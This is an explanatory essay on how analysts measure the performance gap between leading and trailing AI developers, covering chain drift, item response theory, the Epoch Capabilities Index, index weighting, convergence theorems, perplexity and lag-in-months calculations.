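Statisticians often deal with changing baskets by *chaining*. They measure the change from each period to the next on the goods available in both, then multiply the changes together. The result can be wrong even when prices return to where they started. Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread at $3 and two packets of coffee at $10 each month. Coffee then goes on sale for a month at $5, and the household stocks up by buying ten packets along with its usual bread. The sale cuts the bill for the normal basket from $50 to $40, a factor of 0.8. When the sale ends, the bill for the sale month's basket rises from $80 to $130, a factor of 1.625. The chained index is 0.8 × 1.625 = 1.3, a 30% price rise, although every price is the same as before the sale. Economists call this error *chain drift*.

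Benchmarks can produce a similar error because they go out of date. Here is an invented year in which an analyst switches to a harder test in June:

| Date and test | Leader | Trailer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, old test | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| June, old test | 98 | 94 | 4 |
| June, new test | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| December, new test | 95 | 90 | 5 |

The gap shrinks by 16 points on the old test and by 15 on the new one. An analyst who subtracts both changes from the starting gap of 20 gets 20 − 16 − 15 = −11, which would put the trailing developer 11 points ahead, even though it was behind on both tests all year. This calculation includes how much the gap shrinks as each test becomes too easy, but leaves out the new gap that appears when a harder test is introduced.

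Reporting each test's gap without any link doesn't solve the problem either, because the gap would jump from 4 to 20 in June even though neither developer had released anything. Products in shops also come and go quickly. Ehrlich and colleagues found that, for goods such as headphones and memory cards, the rates at which products appeared and disappeared ranged from 4.5% to 13.5% a quarter. One of the formulas they tried gave very different inflation rates depending on which goods it treated as continuing.

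### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) is another way to handle changing tests. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, rather than averaging scores. Psychologists developed the method to compare students who had taken different exams.

In the simplest version, the probability that a model solves a question is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

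θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the question's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters:

| θ − δ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the question | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A computer starts with guesses for all the abilities and difficulties, then adjusts them until the observed right and wrong answers are as probable as it can make them. A question that only strong models solve ends up with a high difficulty, and a model that solves such questions ends up with a high ability. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and the analyst has to choose it.

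The method can compare models that haven't answered the same questions. Suppose most models solve question 1, about half solve question 2 and few solve question 3. If a new model attempts only questions 2 and 3 and solves both, it still gets a high ability estimate. CAISI used the same principle to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from part of the test.

CAISI fitted this one-parameter version to 35 models' answers on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. If every model had answered every question, the models would rank in the same order as by domain-weighted average, because in this version a correct answer to a hard question earns no more credit than a correct answer to an easy one. IRT would then change only the distances between models.

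CAISI's scale runs in points, as chess ratings do, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 against 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. To interpret the 460-point difference, it helps to think in *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. In its later CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, the centre explained that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A difference of 460 points therefore multiplies them by 10^(460/400), which is about 14. (The May evaluation gave the rule as a factor of 3 for every 200 points. That is a rounded version of the same rule, and it would give 12.5.)

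GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance of solving a question that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and a 61% chance of solving one that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores is between about 420 and 500 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a question are 11 to 18 times those of DeepSeek's model. These margins don't account for the choice of tests, which changed the average gap from 4 points to 20, as shown above.

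The factor of 14 describes the odds of success on a single question, and shouldn't be applied to a benchmark's total score. The largest finite ratio in the table of scores is only about 5, on CTF-Archive, where GPT-5.5's odds were 71 to 29 and DeepSeek's 32 to 68. On OTIS-AIME, GPT-5.5's perfect score makes the odds infinite. CAISI's fit includes seven benchmarks that the table leaves out, which may explain part of the difference between 5 and 14, but a mixture of easy and hard questions is enough to produce such a difference. If DeepSeek's model had a 95% chance on half of a test's questions and a 5% chance on the rest, it would score 50% in total. Odds 14 times better would give GPT-5.5 99.6% on the easy half and 43% on the hard half, or 71% in total. The ratio of odds between 71% and 50% is only about 2.5.

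### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses total scores on benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. It therefore has to allow for how widely each benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The new term is α (alpha), the benchmark's *slope*. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. It is shallow when the questions vary widely in difficulty.

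Two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Because the slopes differ between benchmarks, the same ECI gap changes the odds of success by different amounts on each one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. By the formula, that 6.6-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on WeirdML and by 4 on ARC-AGI. On CAISI's scale, a given gap multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question.

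The ECI's scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It also publishes a range of plausible values for each model. The formula doesn't use release dates or developers' names, so the scores don't depend on any assumption that models improve over time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so a plain average would mostly reflect which models were tested on which benchmarks. To check the results, the paper compared its capability scores with METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in those estimates (on a logarithmic scale), compared with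 62% for the typical single benchmark. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had 13 or fewer models to compare.

This method handles the replacement of old tests better than chaining does. It puts all the models and benchmarks into one calculation, so a retired test still helps to score the models that took it. CAISI likewise keeps older benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam in its fit. However, each new batch of data can move every score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's ECI may shift even if its own results haven't changed. An analyst should therefore take both developers' scores from the same edition of the index. The difficulty of new tests is also hard to estimate at first. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it for the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet.

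Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks still affects the ECI. It looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If its collection contained twice as many mathematics tests, a model that was unusually good at mathematics would get a higher ECI. CAISI's equal weights have a similar weakness, because the result depends on what CAISI counts as a domain. Its table for GLM-5.2 has no abstract-reasoning domain, and leaving that domain out of the May table would cut GPT-5.5's domain-weighted lead over DeepSeek from 20.0 points to 16.8.

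### How Artificial Analysis sets its weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and the company's staff choose the tests and the weights. scaling01 objects that this method ignores how difficult each test is and how well it separates models. In the version current in July 2026, tests of coding and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, made up 58% of the index. scaling01 concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Everyday usefulness may be the better thing to measure for a company that wants an office assistant.

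The two approaches gave different results for Kimi K3. scaling01 estimated that the model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Before Kimi K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 used its Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI score of 158.3. A later calculation from the model's first benchmark results gave 155.5. The ranges around the two figures overlap, but the difference is what one would expect if Kimi K3 is better at the agent and coding tasks that Artificial Analysis favours than at other tasks.

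Artificial Analysis also changes its tests often. In October 2026 it moved from version 4.3.2 to version 5.0:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software) | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | – | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | – | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10% | – |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 10% | – |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | – |
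| AA-LCR (long documents) | 5% | – |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% |
| CritPt (physics) | 10% | 10%, with a harder set of questions |

Four tests that were new or had new questions accounted for half the weight. The tests not in the table kept their weights, although the company updated one of them.

Claude Fable 5's score fell from about 65 points to 60 after an earlier change, the move to version 4.1 in June 2026. The figure of 65 is an estimate from two sources. OpenAI's best model had 60.2 points on 7 June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings on another company's website. Fable 5 then entered nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Smaller updates matter less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it changed the models that grade some answers in August, scores rose slightly and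 the rankings stayed largely the same.

A change of version can badly distort a backward-looking lag. An analyst who compared the trailer's version 4.1 score with the leader's old version 4.0 scores would match the trailer with too early a model and overestimate the lag. Both scores have to come from the same version, so somebody must run the new tests on the leader's old models. Raschka (2026) keeps a public gallery of language models that stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. If a model has no score on the new version, the gallery leaves the entry blank rather than carrying over the old score.

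### Whether one number can describe a model

CAISI's scale and the ECI both assume that models differ along a single dimension of ability. If that were exactly true, a model with higher ability would be more likely to answer any given question correctly, and a different choice of tests could reverse the order of two models only by luck. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose the assumption because it is simple.

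A single number approximates many test scores fairly well. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for those in different subjects. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human intelligence tests long ago and called it a general factor. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are.

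Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what the general factor misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum gave positive weight to all its main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at computer-use tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models.

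Later results point the same way. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) recalculates the ECI with only the software tests or only the mathematics tests. Most generations of Claude did better on software than their general ECI would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics difference had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so such specialities may not last.

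Whether the general factor will keep working depends on why it exists. A single underlying ability may make models better at everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if the abilities are separate, a trailing developer could focus on the tests that an index includes and catch up on those without catching up elsewhere.

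The high correlations are also weaker evidence about the gap between leading developers than they seem. They come from collections that mix old and new models, small and large, and a much newer or larger model tends to be better at nearly everything. The leader's and the trailer's best models are usually less than a year apart, so they differ less in general ability, and particular strengths make up more of the difference. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek's model is behind Opus 4.6 overall but ahead on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Those leads are only one to five points and may be partly luck, but if scores depended on a single ability, Opus 4.6 should be ahead on all four tests.

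A single benchmark can also mix several abilities, which its average score hides. Ai2, an American research institute, used a version of IRT with more than one ability per model and found that WildJailbreak, a safety test, contains two kinds of question. The harmful requests mostly reflect a model's safety, while the harmless ones, which check whether a model refuses too often, are more closely linked to general reasoning.

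The estimation is also open to doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians designed the standard methods. One likely difference is the number of test-takers. An exam board may have thousands of students for each question, while CAISI had 35 models, several from the same few companies.

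The single-ability assumption matters most when a model has taken few tests. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score based only on ExploitBench's 41 browser-attack tasks. The other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of hacking, so the institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. But such a margin mostly accounts for the small number of tasks, and it can be too narrow if Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at browser attacks.

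A general index may leave out the ability that a reader cares about. The general ECI includes almost no hacking tests, so a network defender can learn little from it about attackers' tools. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate hacking index, for which the institute added 34 benchmarks. This index can show that one developer's models are better at hacking than their general score suggests. But Epoch AI rescales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the hacking index can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability.

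## How the scale decides whether the gap shrinks or grows

Two developers can appear to converge on one scale and diverge on another, even when the scores come from the same models and tasks. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 10% of the steps in a task and the trailing developer's model on 20%. A few years later, the rates are 1% and 2%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy per step | 10 points | 1 point |
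| Trailing model's errors for each of the leader's | 2 | 2 |
| Gap on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten | 141 points | 122 points |
| Task length the leader's model finishes half the time | 6.6 steps | 69.0 steps |
| Task length the trailing model finishes half the time | 3.1 steps | 34.3 steps |
| Gap in task length | 3.5 steps | 34.7 steps |

The accuracy gap has almost disappeared, the ratio of errors hasn't changed, and the gap in task length has grown tenfold.

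The task lengths follow from a simple model in which a single mistake ruins the task. If ε (epsilon) is the error rate per step, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. That chance is one half when

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

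Which row matters depends on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will see less and less difference between good models. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at the same reliability, and keeps benefiting from better models.

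Error ratios are useful when accuracy is high, but faulty questions can distort them. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90%, a gap of six points, which means DeepSeek's model made 2.5 times as many errors. If 3% of the questions had wrong answer keys and both models lost those marks, the true error rates would be 1% and 7%, a ratio of seven. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

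The lag doesn't have this problem on a single test, because a new scale that keeps all performances in the same order doesn't change when each developer reached them.

### Whether the gap must close in the long run

Fogelson and colleagues at MIT asked whether a developer with a small fixed budget can catch up with one that spends more every year. Their answer depends on *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Both developers' effective compute grows because chips get cheaper and methods improve, but the leader's grows faster because its spending rises too.

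The fixed-budget developer and the leader both start with effective compute C₀. After t years, the fixed-budget developer has aᵗC₀ and the leader has bᵗC₀, where b > a > 1. As an illustration, the researchers assume that each year hardware gains multiply effective compute by 1.36, better methods by 2.8, and the leader's extra spending by another 3. That makes a about 3.8 and b about 11.4. The leader then has 9 times as much effective compute as the fixed-budget developer after two years and 243 times as much after five.

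A performance measure P(C) gives the score of a model trained with compute C. The researchers assume that P is smooth, never falls as compute rises, and is the same for both developers. They then prove two main results.

**If P has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to zero.** With enough compute, a model's score gets as close as you like to P's ceiling, the lowest value that P never exceeds. The fixed-budget developer's compute grows without limit, so its score eventually gets that close too. The leader's score lies between that score and the ceiling, so the gap can't be larger than the distance between them. This holds however large the leader's advantage in compute becomes.

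**If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C**, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Formally, the condition is

P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem also requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls.

The boundary is log log C because the two developers end up a constant distance apart on that scale. Their values of log C are t log a + log C₀ and t log b + log C₀. The difference between these values grows every year, but their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a, which is about 1.8 with the figures above. Taking a second logarithm turns this ratio into a difference of about 0.6. The gap in P is that difference times the slope, between the two developers, of the curve of P against log log C, so the gap approaches zero only if the slope does.

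Very few measures without a ceiling are likely to grow as slowly as log log C. To move up by equal steps on that scale, a developer has to keep squaring its compute, for example from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ and then 10⁸⁰.

Even on a measure with a ceiling, the gap can widen for years before it closes. The researchers illustrate this with the *time horizon* from METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier. This is the length of task, by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leader's horizon double every seven months. Their constants give these results:

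| Years after GPT-4 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 51.3% | 83.0% | 95.8% | 99.8% |
| Fixed-budget developer's success | 29.5% | 49.3% | 69.3% | 92.4% |
| Gap in success | 21.8 points | 33.7 points | 26.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Leader's time horizon | 1.1 hours | 6.3 hours | 37 hours | 1,325 hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | 0.4 hours | 1.0 hours | 2.6 hours | 18 hours |
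| Gap in time horizon | 0.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 35 hours | 1,307 hours |

The gap in success rates widens at first because the leader reaches the middle of the scale, where scores rise fastest, while the other developer is still near the bottom. It narrows once the leader's score is close to the maximum. Under the same trend, the gap in time horizon keeps growing.

In this illustration the lag grows as well. The fixed-budget developer moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed, so it is 0.9 years behind after two years and 3.6 years behind after eight. Over those six years, the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls by two thirds. Real trailing developers have done better. The model implies a lag of about 19 months for autumn 2026, whereas most estimates for Chinese and open-weight models that year were between three and eight months. One likely reason is that companies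 such as DeepSeek and Moonshot don't keep their budgets fixed.

Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the theorems don't give a date for convergence. The leader's spending may stop growing exponentially if revenue doesn't keep up. If compute grew as a power of time instead, the gap would still close on the same measures, but later. Growth slower than that could change the results, especially for measures without a ceiling. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow the others down, but the researchers argue that the fixed-budget developer would still catch up on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. They exclude contests in which only the order counts and a tiny lead can be worth as much as a large one, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest.

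The bounded result also applies only to a fixed test. Evaluators keep replacing tests that have become too easy, so scores can converge on one benchmark after another without the trailing developer ever catching up on the newest tasks.

### What counts as an equal step

Every scale implies that some improvements are equally large. The four common types of measure do this differently:

| Measure | Improvements of equal size | Limit | Most useful for |
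|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The same number of extra tasks solved out of 100 | 100% | A fixed set of jobs where every failure costs about the same |
| Prediction loss | The same factor on the probability a model gives to the correct next token | A floor, because no model can predict text perfectly | Developers who want to forecast how strong a model will be |
| Elo-type rating | The same factor on the odds of winning or of solving a task | None | Direct competition, or work where rare failures are expensive |
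| Time horizon | The same number of extra hours of human work | None | Handing over longer projects |

*Prediction loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text, and lower is better. Loss has a minimum above zero because no model could guess every next word. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap in loss between two developers closes as both approach this minimum.

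A small change in loss can matter a great deal for a long answer. If a task requires T correct tokens and L is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, the chance of success is roughly e^(−LT). When the error rate is small, it is about L × T, so halving L halves the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving L takes about 90 times as much training compute. At the growth rates in their illustration, the leader would need 1.8 years for each halving and the fixed-budget developer 3.4 years. The gap in accuracy would close, but the leader would keep pulling ahead in reliability, measured by the number of nines in 99%, 99.9% and so on. The extra reliability may matter to a hospital or a bank, but someone drafting emails probably won't notice it.

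*Elo-type ratings*, such as Arena's and CAISI's, usually follow the chess rule that each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A rating gap can persist after it stops mattering for some purposes. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so people who want a program that beats humans no longer need the strongest one, but the strongest engines can keep gaining rating points against each other. Researchers have found that ratings in several board games rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which is fast enough to allow a permanent and growing gap.

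The gap in time horizon can look steady or growing, depending on whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm because it makes progress roughly a straight line. Equal steps on that scale represent doublings rather than extra hours. In the example at the start of this section, the leader's model always finishes tasks about twice as long as the trailing model's, so the gap would stay nearly constant on a logarithmic chart but grow tenfold on an ordinary one. A manager deciding which projects to delegate needs the actual task lengths, because one model can complete a 50-step project and the other can't.

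### Why the American lead was both 2.7% and eight months

In spring 2026, two estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI differed widely. Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. CAISI's May evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points, or about eight months, behind the American frontier.

The 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating. Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1,503, which is 39 points above the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. Those 39 points are 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating and 2.6% of the American model's, so Stanford HAI must have divided by the Chinese rating. It wasn't consistent about this elsewhere. The report's summary gives the 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3%, which comes from dividing by the leading model's rating, while the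 main text gives it as 3.4%, which comes from dividing by the trailing model's.

Neither percentage means much, because the zero point of an Elo-type scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but neither change would affect the predictions of who wins. The difference in points is meaningful, because on the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters who have a preference choose the American model about 56% of the time.

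Stanford HAI's own figures also show that the gap had recently grown. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the best American model, which corresponds to winning 49.3% of votes. By March 2026, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind, which corresponds to 44.4%. The gap was still small, but "effectively closed" was a more accurate description in early 2025.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in accuracy and the 2.7% is a percentage of a rating, so they can't be compared, though a reader would naturally take them as points on one trend.

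CAISI's 460-point gap is on the same type of scale as Arena's, but it compares different models on different tasks. Opus 4.6, the American model in Stanford HAI's comparison, scored 999 on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 199 points behind it, so more than half of CAISI's gap comes from using the stronger GPT-5.5. A 199-point lead means that Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, compared with odds of 1.25 to 1 in Arena's votes. Much of that difference is probably due to the tasks. CAISI uses hard problems with right and wrong answers, while many Arena questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

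CAISI's chart has a trend line for each country's best models, but CAISI doesn't claim that the American lead is growing. If the lines move apart, the American models' advantage in odds is increasing, but their lead in accuracy could still be shrinking. Suppose two models go from 90% and 80% on a test to 99.9% and 99%. The accuracy gap falls from 10 percentage points to 0.9, while the gap on CAISI's scale rises from 141 points to 402.

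### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by prediction loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and its logarithm is the loss. Pachocki wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field would agree on common limits.

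OpenAI published log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. It is hard to tell from these figures how much more the later models can do.

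Unlike benchmark scores, loss keeps improving after models have solved all the questions on a test. It can also reveal changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the apparent acceleration, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

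The main objection to using loss is that it measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, models practise tasks and developers reward good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The article also includes Anthropic's loss curve.

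Kaplan's evidence includes OpenAI's published losses, which he sets beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and is less capable, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern to a lesser degree, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

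This makes loss a poor measure of who is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A rival that matched GPT-4's loss in 2023 and then stopped improving would have appeared nearly level with OpenAI for that whole period, while falling far behind on most tasks.

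Open-weight models provide evidence from outside the two companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compares reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity and estimates that their ECI scores rise about half as fast as the open-weight frontier's, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he calculated perplexity on code, web text or other training data. He isn't sure it holds for closed models.

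Comparing different developers' losses is harder still. Kaplan warns that the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. OpenAI tested its models on unpublished text from its own codebase, which may resemble their training data. The average loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 250, the average is 1.0 when the passage is split into 250 tokens and 1.25 when it is split into 200. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

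Using the measure as a limit would also affect what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's concerns. Developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time before the next limit to find better training methods. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements alongside loss, so these are stronger arguments against a limit on loss alone than against publishing loss. Kaplan also supports publishing it.

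According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The ECI is the natural alternative for comparing developers, since it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Under Fogelson and colleagues' assumptions, two developers' losses must eventually converge because loss cannot fall below a fixed minimum. ECI scores, however, have no upper limit and rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a leader whose compute keeps growing faster than its rivals' would gain points on them every year.

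## Converting a score gap into months

Few readers know how big a ten-point gap on the ECI is, so analysts usually convert a score gap into months. The four common methods are to compare the dates on which the leader and trailer passed fixed scores, find the leader's models that scored just above and just below the trailer's, measure the distance between two trend lines, and find the last day on which the leader was no better than the trailer is now. Their results can differ by several months on the same data.

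Most of the examples below use one set of ECI scores, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Some differ slightly from the scores quoted earlier, which came from older editions of the index. These models set the records between August 2025 and June 2026, and all of them are closed American models:

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
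| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The trailer in most of the examples is Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 152.0.

### Matching dates at fixed scores

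Analysts compared dates in this way long before there were AI benchmarks. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published a report on trade with the Soviet bloc. Its chapter *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* pairs American computers with similar Soviet ones:

| Soviet computer and date | Lag | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ural 1 (1955) | 1 year | IBM 650 |
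| Ural 4 (1962) | 7 years | IBM 702 |
| Nairi 1 (1964) | 4 years | IBM 1620 |
| BESM-6 (1966) | 4 years | IBM 7094 |
| ES series (1972–3) | 6–8 years | IBM 360 series |

These lags average 4.6 years. The same table gives the dates of each country's first computer in three successive generations, and those lags (six, four and seven years) average 5.7 years. The lags compare different events, because the American dates are for first commercial installation and the Soviet dates are for first industrial production. The paired computers are also only roughly equivalent. The Soviet bloc's version of the IBM 360 performed slightly worse than the original, so the true lag was longer than six to eight years.

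Benchmark scores allow closer matches. The analyst picks a series of scores, finds the date on which each side first reached each of them, and subtracts. With a threshold at every second ECI point, the data up to 30 June 2026 look like this:

| ECI | Leader first reached it | Open-weight models first reached it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 16 April 2025 (o3) | 6 November 2025 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 6.7 |
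| 148 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 27 January 2026 (Kimi K2.5) | 5.7 |
| 150 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 7 April 2026 (GLM-5.1) | 8.0 |
| 152 | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 16 June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 6.9 |
| 154 | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | not yet | more than 6.6 |
| 156 | 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | not yet | more than 4.8 |
| 158 | 5 March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | not yet | more than 3.8 |
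| 160 | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | not yet | more than 2.2 |
| 162 | 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | not yet | more than 0.7 |

The four completed lags average 6.8 months. The other five are *censored*, which means that the analyst knows only that they are longer than the time elapsed so far. Treating them as if they had ended on 30 June would cut the average to 5.0 months, which is clearly too low, since every one of those waits was still running. (Kimi K3 ended two of them in July, at 7.1 and 5.3 months.)

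Leaving out the censored lags can also mislead, depending on how the analyst dates the rest. If a chart plots each lag at the date when the leader reached the score, the most recent months can include only scores that the trailer matched quickly, so the gap will always seem to have just shrunk. Plotting each lag at the date when the trailer matched the score avoids this. But if the trailer stopped improving, no new lags would appear, and the last figure on the chart would stay the same while the leader kept improving.

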